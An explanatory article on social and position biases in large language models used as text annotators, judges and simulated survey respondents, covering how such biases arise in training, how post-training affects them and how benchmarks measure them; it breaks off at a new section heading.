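# Social and order biases in large language models used as annotators and simulated respondents

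## Using a language model to predict human judgments

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Llama, is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Since about 2023, social scientists, survey researchers and software companies have used LLMs to make judgments they previously paid people to make, such as whether a comment is toxic or which of two answers is more helpful. The models are fast and very cheap, but whether their answers match the ones people would have given depends a good deal on which people, and on what exactly the user wants to predict.

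The practice has three main forms. An *annotator* assigns labels or scores to texts. For example, a researcher with 50,000 tweets might put each one into a prompt, ask "Is this toxic or not toxic?" and record the answer. An *LLM judge* scores an answer or picks the better of two. Given two explanations of why the sky is blue, it returns "A" or "B", and developers use thousands of these judgments to rank models or train new ones. A *simulated respondent* answers as a described person would. The prompt might describe a 67-year-old retired nurse in Ohio and ask whether the government should spend more on buses. A thousand such simulated respondents form a "silicon sample", used in place of a sample of people.

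Annotation and simulation both rely on a model that predicts text. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) compares the result to a very large logistic regression: the model condenses the input into thousands of numerical features, weights them, and turns the total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Post-training* then adjusts the model on instructions, sample answers and human or automated ratings, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise just continue the text. The *prompt* is the text the user supplies. When the prompt asks for "toxic" or "not toxic", the label is a probable continuation of the prompt, which may not be true, and nothing in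 the procedure determines whose judgment it reflects.

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), an early and widely cited test, compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Both followed the same written instructions to label 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about content moderation on social media, for relevance, topic, stance and framing. ChatGPT matched the labels of trained political science students about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. But the study measured accuracy only on texts where both students had agreed, which excluded the contested ones. It also asked questions like "Is this tweet about content moderation?", which have an answer that a careful reader can defend, so the result may not carry over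 to questions like "Is this tweet offensive?", on which careful readers differ.

The other two uses became popular at about the same time. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Argyle and colleagues published an influential paper on simulated survey samples that same year. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on LLM annotation in social science. They found that 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model.

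### A fact, an average or a spread

Validating a model means comparing its output with a target, and "human judgment" can refer to several different targets. Sometimes the target is a fact, such as whether a tweet names a member of Congress. Anyone can look up the answer, so the model's accuracy doesn't depend on who the raters were.

Sometimes the target of prediction is a group's average judgment, such as the share of American women who would find a comment toxic. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines this target as the expected judgment of a randomly drawn member of the group, recorded as a number between 0 and 1. Nobody observes this average directly, so researchers usually estimate it by asking many members. The toxicity dataset that Amin and colleagues used has at least 50 raters from the relevant group for each of its 120 comments. If the group's average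 is 30% and a model estimates 40%, the model is off by ten percentage points, even though the average is a fact about the group and not about the comment.

The third possible target is the spread of judgments within the group. Suppose everyone in one group answers 3 on a five-point scale, while in another group half answer 1 and half answer 5. Both groups average 3. A model that always returns 3 gets both averages right but is badly wrong about the second group's answers, so a test for this target has to compare whole distributions of answers. Amin and colleagues consider the spread harder to predict than the average. Simulated respondents usually need to reproduce it, because surveys are often meant to show how many people hold each view.

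The same label can stand for different prediction targets, such as an annotator's personal opinion or a judgment against set criteria. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached a kappa of 0.20, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Another group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 0.78. The third group answered the question about criteria with only a short definition, and reached 0.15. The detailed guidelines, rather than the change of question, therefore account for the higher agreement.

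Röttger and colleagues use the term *descriptive* annotation for asking annotators their own opinion and *prescriptive* annotation for asking them to apply a rulebook. Someone studying what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation and should keep the disagreement between annotators as data. For a platform enforcing a policy, which needs prescriptive annotation, disagreement is a sign of error. If the rulebook is good, a label can be treated much like a fact. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset builders had chosen neither approach, and a model's score against such a dataset is hard to interpret.

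### Random and systematic error

Labels can miss any of these targets through random error, which scatters them, or systematic error, which shifts them in one direction. Fang and colleagues illustrate the difference with simulated data in which the true slope between two variables is 0.50. Adding one point to every score of the predictor left the estimated slope at 0.49, whereas random noise shrank it to 0.29. Systematic error is the milder problem when it affects every text equally. But social bias affects groups differently, and a one-point shift applied only to texts by one group creates a difference between groups where none exists.

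The obvious remedy for an unsteady annotator is to ask it several times and average, and this works on random error only. Repeated answers from one model to one prompt settle on that model's typical answer, which may be nowhere near the group's. Amin and colleagues write the expected squared error of an average of *k* answers as

MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

μ is the systematic error, V is the variance of a single answer around the model's typical answer, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different answers after the systematic error is removed. Only the last term shrinks as *k* grows. In an invented example, a group's true average is 30%, the model's answers centre on 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and γ is zero. One answer then has an expected squared error of 100 + 25, or a root-mean-square error of about 11.2 points. Averaging 25 answers lowers the expected squared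 error to 100 + 1, or about 10.0 points, so the 24 extra calls reduce the error by roughly one point.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 defensible task designs. The designs varied, for example, in whether a prompt held one tweet or six and whether it asked for a confidence score. Repeated runs of the same design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. The median was 0.76 between designs and 0.54 against the majority label of human raters. The margin of error for the estimated share of offensive tweets was 1.5 points from sampling alone, 1.6 after adding the variation between runs, and 11.1 after also adding the variation between task designs. Rerunning one prompt therefore checks only the smallest of these sources of error.

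The ChatGPT study shows the same pattern. Two runs of the model gave the same label 91% of the time, or 97% at a setting that makes the output less random, while two trained annotators agreed 79% of the time. But the model's accuracy on the simple question of whether a text was relevant ranged from 59% to 83% across the four sets of texts.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated 29 comparisons 50 times each on two small OpenAI models used as judges. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and it took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-repeat verdict with 95% probability. This calculation measures agreement with the judge's usual verdict, not with human preferences.

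Pooling different models helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

### Two meanings of "positional"

In work on LLM judges, *position* means an option's place in the prompt. Suppose a judge sees answers X and Y and picks the one in the first slot, then sees them in reverse order and picks the first slot again. Its verdict has changed from X to Y although neither answer changed. The swap-flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is reversed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates from 24% to 53% across four judges that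 had to name a winner. A judge that chose between the answers at random, with equal odds, would have a rate of about 50%, so the rate reflects random error as well as any consistent preference for one slot.

In feminist philosophy and the social sciences, *positionality* is the idea that what people know and how they judge depends on their position, meaning their place in society. *NLPositionality* (2023) applies this idea to datasets and models, borrowing the notion of "the social and cultural position of a model" from Cambo and Gergle. For example, a model has a position in this sense if its toxicity labels are closer to one ethnic group's labels than to another's.

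In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) propose largely replacing the word "bias". They argue that bias is a deviation from a standard, that people who use the word tend not to state the standard, and that open-ended conversation with a model may not have one. That seems right about conversation. In annotation, however, the researcher can name the standard, such as a particular group's judgments or a rulebook, and "bias" is a usable word once that standard is stated.

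A language model used as a judge can both favor the answer shown first and reflect the preferences of some groups of people more than others. Swapping the order of the answers can reveal the order bias, but it doesn't show whose preferences the verdicts reflect. Comparing the verdicts with those of different groups can show this, but order bias will distort the comparison unless researchers also swap the order.

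### Prejudice reproduced and prejudice added

If human raters' judgments are the standard, the standard includes the raters' prejudice. Suppose a researcher has pairs of short texts with the same content, one in Standard American English (SAE) and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The numbers below are invented.

| | SAE texts called toxic | AAVE texts called toxic | Gap |
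|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Model A | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Model B | 10% | 24% | 14 points |

The raters penalise the dialect by 5 points. Model A reproduces that penalty, so it correctly predicts these raters' averages. It might still flag different texts from the ones the raters flagged, so a careful test would also compare their judgments text by text. Model B penalises the dialect by 14 points, 9 more than the raters do.

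This split requires the human ratings in the first row of the table. An audit of the models alone would find gaps of 5 and 14 points but could not show how much of either came from people. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on names and dialect in this way, without human ratings of the same pairs. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models' biases can differ from human ones, so it would be a mistake to assume that models merely mirror people when human ratings are missing. It adds that readers need to know which population or procedure set the reference standard.

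Model A may still be unacceptable, depending on its use. If the purpose is to learn how these raters react to AAVE, the 5-point gap is a real finding that the model predicts correctly. But if a platform is going to delete whatever the model labels toxic, the label has to describe the text itself. The two versions of each text have the same content, so they should get the same label. Matching the raters doesn't justify the gap in that case, because the raters were wrong in the same way.

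There is decent evidence that real labels partly reflect the rater. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowd workers whether tweets could offend anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The same AAVE tweets averaged 0.55 when workers saw only the tweet and 0.44 when the instructions also pointed out the dialect. The paper raises the possibility that some of the drop may come from workers not wanting to look prejudiced. Pointing out the dialect also had no significant effect on whether workers were personally offended.

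The same paper trained a classifier, much simpler than an LLM, on an existing set of human-labelled tweets. Among tweets that the raters had not called offensive, it flagged 46% of those in AAVE and 9% of those in white-aligned English. These errors are disagreements with the raters' labels, so they add to any prejudice already in those labels.

The raters' average also depends on who the raters are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) collected ratings from demographically and politically varied participants. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAVE posts as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. Model A's 15% is therefore correct for one panel, and a differently recruited panel might have given 12% or 20%. A model that returned 10% for both dialects would underestimate the original panel's figure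 for the AAVE texts by five points, but a platform whose written policy doesn't mention dialect should probably still prefer it to Model A.

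## How social associations are learned from training text

A language model can learn from its pretraining text to link nurses with women, even though no programmer wrote that link into it.

### From word counts to probabilities

The *log loss* at any point in the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.8 costs 0.22, and a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss. If a share p(w) of the occurrences of some phrase continue with token w, and the model gives w the probability q(w), the average loss after that phrase is

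L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Suppose "the nurse said" occurs 1,000 times, followed by "she" 800 times and by "he" 200 times. If q is the probability the model gives to "she", then

L = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The derivative, −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.8, where the loss is 0.50. The loss rises to 0.69 at q = 0.5 and to 0.93 at q = 0.99. With any number of possible tokens, the loss is still lowest when q matches p, because L equals the entropy of p, which the model cannot change, plus a term that is zero when q matches p and positive otherwise. By this measure, a model that gave "he" and "she" equal chances after "the nurse said" would be a worse model of the text.

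Real models only approximate these frequencies. They use the same parameters for every phrase rather than keeping a separate count for each, so what a model learns from "the nurse said" also affects its predictions after "the nurse sighed", even if the second phrase never occurred in the training text.

*Decoding*, the step that turns probabilities into words, can amplify what the model learned. A program that draws words in proportion to their probabilities writes "she" 80% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely word writes "she" 100% of the time, and the 200 male nurses disappear from its output. A common setting called *temperature* (T) can give results in between. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so that at T = 0.7 a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.88.

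This matters for annotation because researchers often take the most likely label so that they get the same one every time. For example, a model might give "toxic" a probability of 0.48 for a text in SAE and 0.52 for its AAVE version. That difference of four percentage points changes the label from "not toxic" to "toxic". If the probabilities were 0.10 and 0.14, both texts would be labeled "not toxic" and the labels would not show the difference. The gap in labels therefore depends a good deal on how many texts are near the cutoff.

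Decoding is probably not the only source of amplification. In *How Far Can Bias Go*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the training text of OLMo 7B, which is public, with more than three million passages that OLMo models wrote about 220 occupations. The basic model's output underrepresented women slightly more than its training text did. This happened under all four decoding settings, including plain sampling, which would have preserved the 80% in the nurse example. Part of the difference may come from the counting method, because the researchers discarded every model-written passage that mentioned both genders but counted gendered words in the training text sentence by sentence.

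### Associations as distances between words

Well before there were chatbots, researchers had shown that algorithms can learn associations of this kind from text. A *word embedding* represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm fits to how words occur together in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this similarity. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

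In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-Like Biases* in the journal *Science*. They introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, modelled on a psychological test that times how fast people sort words into paired categories. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word w is

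s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

If flowers average 0.10, insects average −0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.10, then d is 1.6, where the maximum is about 2.

Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, and names common among white Americans were closer to them than names common among Black Americans. Male names were closer to words about careers, and female names to words about family. In a related test, the association of occupation words with women correlated with the actual share of women in those jobs. The occupation result reflects a fact about the labour market, while the ranking of Black and white names reflects a prejudice. The algorithm learned both in the same way because nothing in it separates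 accurate associations from unfair ones.

Thaler and colleagues cite earlier findings that bias measured inside a model may correlate only weakly with its performance on actual tasks. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a model will mislabel text.

### What skews the frequencies

A model that matched its training text perfectly would still be wrong about the world wherever the text is wrong. One reason the text can be wrong is that some groups write more of it than others. Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male, and developers train many models on text from both sites.

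Training text also reflects whom people write about. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to earlier research that Thaler and colleagues cite. In their own sample of OLMo's training text, only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones, and women appeared less often than US labour statistics would imply. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, counted group terms in a 100-million-word collection meant to resemble what a child hears and reads. Male terms made up 2.07% of it and female terms 1.03%.

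Writers also leave out what they expect readers to assume. Someone may write "a male nurse" because the man's gender seems worth mentioning, but just "a nurse" for a woman. This *reporting bias* can push word counts toward or against a stereotype. Here it works against the stereotype, because "male" appears next to "nurse" more often than the number of male nurses would suggest. A model learns from text how often people mention something, which can differ a lot from how often it occurs.

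Age is a well-documented recent case of text and images departing from the facts. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Many came from searches for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" or "neighbour". For celebrities, the researchers used true ages instead of guesses from faces, and found that the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In sales, service and production jobs, women were older than men in every census year examined, while Google's images showed the men as older. The census comparison is coarse because ages by gender were available only for five broad industries, not for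 single occupations.

The celebrity images show that a collection can be misleading even when every item in it is accurate. The recorded age of each actress was correct. The distortion comes from which people get photographed and posted, so checking the training data for false statements would not reveal it.

To look for the same pattern in language models, Guilbeault and colleagues scored each of the 3,495 categories by its cosine distance from male and female sentences and from sentences about young and old people. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older people, with a correlation of 0.87. This correlation relates two scores from inside the model and doesn't translate into years of age. Eight other models showed similar patterns.

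In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues tested ChatGPT by having GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When the same model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants got higher scores, and scores rose more with age for men than for women. Young women, however, scored higher than young men. The researchers did not retrain any model, and they leave open how the age gap gets into the text and from there into ChatGPT. They suggest that more gender-balanced contributors might reduce the gap, but their data can't establish whether this would work.

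### Names, dialect and topics as cues

The résumé prompts included a name but did not state gender. To predict text well, a model has to use any information that helps, including names, because different words follow "Emily" and "Jacob". As an invented example, suppose the training text calls women "caring" 6 times per 1,000 descriptions and men 3 times. If a name belongs to a woman 90% of the time and carries no other information, the model should predict "caring" at a rate of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7 per 1,000 descriptions. It can make this prediction even for a name that never appeared near "caring" in the training text.

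In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found that models' internal representations of first names correlate with how often women and men bear those names. An occupation mentioned in the prompt also shifts a name's representation. In their example, the representation becomes more feminine when the name appears beside "nurse" and more masculine beside "comedian". A word's cue to group membership can therefore change with the surrounding text, and several weak cues in a text can add up.

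Facts about a person's life can also identify a group. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, removed the grammatical marks of gender from 958 French patient records and asked nine models to guess each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for "uncertain". Although only 52% of the patients were male, Llama-3.1-8B leaned heavily towards "male", scoring 2.25 out of a possible 3. Some other models mostly kept to the middle. The models associated being retired with "male" and being a student with "female", and most also associated smoking or drinking with "male". Five of nine human annotators relied on such cues too, while the other four mostly stayed neutral. Because the researchers asked for a guess, the results show that the models can extract gender from these facts, but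 not that they use it in other tasks, such as rating a symptom.

A model can also learn social associations from dialect. In African American Vernacular English (AAVE), "he be working" means that he works regularly. If hostile replies or moderators' warnings often follow such sentences in the training text, the model learns to predict hostility after them, even if the word "Black" never appears. Deleting names and group labels before annotation would leave the dialect in place, along with topical cues such as a mention of a particular church or neighbourhood.

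### Evidence that the text is the cause

Much of the evidence for this account is correlational. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested over 780 model copies saved at different points in training, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as one that calls a country's people lazy and one that calls them diligent. A model's bias score is the share of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% is neutral. In a small OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly level.

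For each pair, Yahia and colleagues also measured how strongly the two key words go together in the model's own training text, using *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. At the start of training, PMI didn't predict which sentence the model favoured. From about step 2,000 it did, in two model families and after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length.

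That timing fits the account well, but a correlation between text and output doesn't establish what causes the bias. Documents that pair "nurse" with "she" also differ from other documents in topic, tone and source, and any of these could produce the association. The correlation also doesn't show how much the bias would fall if someone changed the counts.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested how editing the training text affects gender bias. They trained early saved copies of two OLMo 2 models further, once on the original text and once on an edited version. In documents that mentioned a profession for which the model showed bias, they replaced the stereotypical pronouns with those of the other gender. To measure bias, they gave the model sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person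 the pronoun refers to. They defined bias as the model's accuracy with stereotypical pronouns minus its accuracy with the others. The edit changed less than 1% of the tokens, but bias fell in both models, for both male-typed and female-typed professions.

This is the most direct evidence that pronoun frequencies cause gender bias, because the text and its order were otherwise unchanged. But the experiment covered a short stretch of early training, and each test used only 18 to 91 sentence pairs on which the model had already shown bias. The researchers also reversed the stereotypical pronouns instead of balancing them, so the result doesn't show how biased a model trained on balanced text would be.

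Text that pairs pronouns with professions may not be the only cause of a model's gender bias. In a parallel experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues removed every recent document in which two related terms, such as "Paris" and "France", occurred together. The model learned fewer of the affected facts, but its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above that of a baseline that always guessed the most common answer. Tracing an output to particular documents is even harder. When the researchers used standard search methods to find the texts most relevant to a quiz question or fact, GPT-5 judged that between 10% and 61% of those texts contained enough information to answer it, depending on the dataset and method. A stereotype is spread over far more documents than a fact about a capital city, so there is good reason to doubt a list of documents said to be responsible for a biased label.

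Other experiments intervene on the model and leave the text alone. Yahia and colleagues ran each sentence through a model normally, then again with random noise added to the word that names the group, and then a third time with the noise still there but one internal state restored from the normal run. They report how much of the original preference came back:

NIE = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

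If the preference for the stereotyped sentence is 0.10 in the normal run, 0.02 with noise and 0.08 after restoration, the *normalized indirect effect* is 0.75, because restoration recovers 0.06 of the 0.08 lost to noise. A high value shows that the restored state helps produce the preference in that sentence. It doesn't identify which text the preference came from, but post-training seems unlikely to be the main source because it left the pattern largely unchanged.

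Rebalancing a whole corpus before training is closer to what a developer would want to do. Trhlik and colleagues took their 100-million-word collection, added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, and trained small models on the result. This enlarged the corpus by about 59%, so they also trained a control model on the original collection plus an equal number of randomly duplicated sentences. Adding the swapped copies clearly reduced bias, while random duplication reduced it only slightly.

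Trhlik and colleagues then tried removing toxic language. Deleting toxic sentences lowered bias more than deleting the same number of harmless ones did. But having a larger LLM rewrite the toxic sentences politely lowered it surprisingly little. If hostile wording were the whole cause, rewriting should have worked about as well as deletion. The researchers suspect that the larger model introduced its own biases. Deletion may also have worked partly by removing mentions of the groups, which rewriting would keep. The models they tested resemble BERT, an older design that fills in missing words, and they recommend checking any promising method on larger models.

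Some sentences also make little sense after the genders are swapped. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) note that simple swaps can ignore the social context of a gendered word and match real text poorly, which can make the model worse at language in general. They report that adding suitable context avoids this loss.

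Coarser changes to the training data have less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same size that differed only in their training data. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their benchmarks, but moved race scores up on one and down on the other. Using a quality filter to keep only the highest-ranked documents raised bias by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

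Some of these differences may be noise, because only one model was trained on each dataset. Ten models trained on the same data, but from different random starting points, varied by 3.9 points in their overall score on one benchmark and by 19.4 points in their score for stereotypes about physical appearance. So even a user who knows exactly what text a model was trained on has to test the model to find out how biased its labels will be.

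## What post-training removes and what it leaves

Most people who annotate with language models use ones that have had post-training, which discourages answers that people object to. GPT-4, for instance, overwhelmingly disagrees with the statement that women are bad at managing people. Post-training does much less to ensure that the model gives the same label to the same text when the author's name changes from Ben to Julia.

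### How examples and ratings change the answers

*Instruction tuning* uses the same log loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. If none of those answers calls a nationality lazy, the model learns to give such answers a low probability.

Training on ratings usually comes next. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to their choices. It gives each answer a score r, such that

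P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developers then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The balance between two answers therefore shifts only if their scores differ.

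In an invented example with β = 1, a model asked whether the members of some group are lazy answers "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 70%. Raters dislike "yes", so "no" scores 4 points higher. The odds of "no" grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, and "yes" drops below 1%. The same model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.52 for a tweet in AAVE and 0.48 for its SAE version. A rater who sees only the AAVE tweet, with one label or the other, may find both labels reasonable. If the labels score equally, the probabilities stay at 0.52 and 0.48. To notice the gap between dialects, the rater would have to see both versions together, or many texts in each dialect.

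Real training is more complicated than this example. Learning not to insult a group may well change a model's other answers about that group, since they share parameters. Raters may also share the prejudice, in which case the model learns it from their ratings. But the example fits the explanation that Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) give for their results in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. Developers know about open racism and filter and rate against it, whereas common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat the two dialects equally.

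### What StereoSet and BBQ measure

StereoSet, from 2020, is one of two older question sets still cited as evidence that a model is unbiased. It gives a model a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated way to complete a passage. The stereotype score is the share of items on which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version than to the anti-stereotyped one, and the ideal is 50%. The unrelated version checks basic comprehension of the passage. An overall score of 50% can hide bias, since a model could reach it by always preferring the stereotype for one group and always rejecting it for another.

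BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, consists of multiple-choice questions about short stories. A story might mention two unemployed people, one Black and one white, followed by the question of who didn't work hard enough to keep their job. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is that it can't be determined. The other version contains the answer and tests whether the model still finds it when it contradicts the stereotype.

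*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly declined to choose on 98% of the ambiguous questions. The lowest rate for any category was 94%, for age, and the rate for race was 99.9%.

This is decent evidence that GPT-4 avoids blatant inferences about groups, but it doesn't show that the model is unbiased as an annotator. A BBQ question names the groups, invites a stereotype fairly obviously and supplies a safe option. A model could get a perfect score by learning to take the safe option whenever a question looks like that. An annotation prompt usually contains a text, perhaps with a name or some dialect in it, and two labels, with no "can't be determined" option. Both question sets have also been public for years, so a newer model may have seen the items in training. A bad score is still a good reason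 to look for another model.

### Open statements and reactions to dialect

Hofmann and colleagues compared what models openly say about African Americans with how they react to AAVE when nobody mentions race. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Each prompt contained a tweet and asked about its author, for example by having the model complete "a person who says … tends to be". The researchers compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" after AAVE and after SAE. In one setting, the SAE texts were translations of 2,019 AAVE tweets, so that "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". In the other, the AAVE and SAE tweets were unrelated. The two settings gave broadly consistent results, and the published results combine them.

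The adjectives that the models linked to AAVE were, on average, less favourable than those Americans chose for African Americans in any survey in a series going back to 1933. When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives.

The researchers also presented the models with hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAVE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with AAVE and 22.8% with SAE. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggest that a general bias against nonstandard writing can't explain the stereotypes.

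To isolate the effect of training on human ratings, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the openly stated adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The average for the adjectives linked to dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference well within chance. The strength of the dialect stereotypes rose slightly, from 0.153 to 0.187, which could also easily be chance (p = 0.3, with nine prompts per model). The evidence therefore supports the claim that training on ratings left dialect prejudice roughly unchanged, but not the stronger claim in the paper's discussion that models trained this way have more of it. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are successive commercial models, so other changes between them could also have contributed to the results.

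These models are old, and the results are best read as a record of how past models behaved. The study tested judgments of a speaker. It did not test toxicity labels for tweets, though a prompt asking for one might trigger the same associations.

### Word associations and decisions

Bai and colleagues looked for a similar split across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, in eight models with post-training. In their word association test, the prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and asks the model to write one of two names, say Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

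bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype of women) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype of men) − 1

If Julia gets six of seven family words and one of seven office words, and Ben gets the rest, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.71. An even split gives 0, and a complete reversal of the stereotype gives −1.

In one response GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones, which gave it the maximum score. The contrast with its BBQ results is striking, but a slight association could produce the same score as a strong one, because the test has no neutral option and a model that has sorted the first few words by a pattern may continue it. Llama 2 7B averaged close to zero, which may mean that it had weaker associations or that, as a small model, it sorted the words more or less at random.

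A second test measured bias in decisions. The model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them to two roles, such as leading a workshop on weddings and leading one on management. In the main run, the models' assignments followed the stereotype 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from unbiased assignment.

The word score matters for annotation only if it predicts the model's decisions. Bai and colleagues found that it did in GPT-4, where a one-unit increase in the score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If the odds start at even, that raises the probability from 50% to 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt. It had already written "Julia" or "Ben" next to "wedding" when it chose who should lead the wedding workshop, so part of the link may come from the model staying consistent with its own text. The researchers combined the tasks so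 that they could pair each word score with a decision, and they acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word lists.

The averages from the separate tests tell a less encouraging story. In the supplement, Bai and colleagues list both scores for every stereotype, averaged over the eight models:

| Stereotype | Word association (0 = unbiased) | Stereotyped decisions (50% = unbiased) |
|---|---|---|
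| Dark and light skin | 0.78 | 54% |
| Black and white names | −0.03 | 72% |
| Hispanic and white names | −0.02 | 74% |
| Asian and white names | −0.03 | 78% |
| Women, men and careers | 0.36 | 74% |

Across all 21 stereotypes, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.1. A tester who relied on word associations would have passed these models on Black, Hispanic and Asian names, where the decisions were among the most biased. Refusals complicate the comparison a little, because some models declined to make many of the decisions about skin tone, guilt and weapons.

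The word scores weren't very stable either. GPT-4 scored 0.89 for Hispanic names in a pilot around the start of 2024 and −0.002 in the replication that spring. Adding an instruction to treat all groups equally lowered its average score from 0.40 to 0.24. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the word test with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that reasoning reduced bias only in some cases, so a score from one setting may not hold in another.

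None of these experiments measured labels, so I would run a matched-pair test on the labels themselves even when the word association score is low. A high score is further reason to run one.

### What reasoning tokens measure

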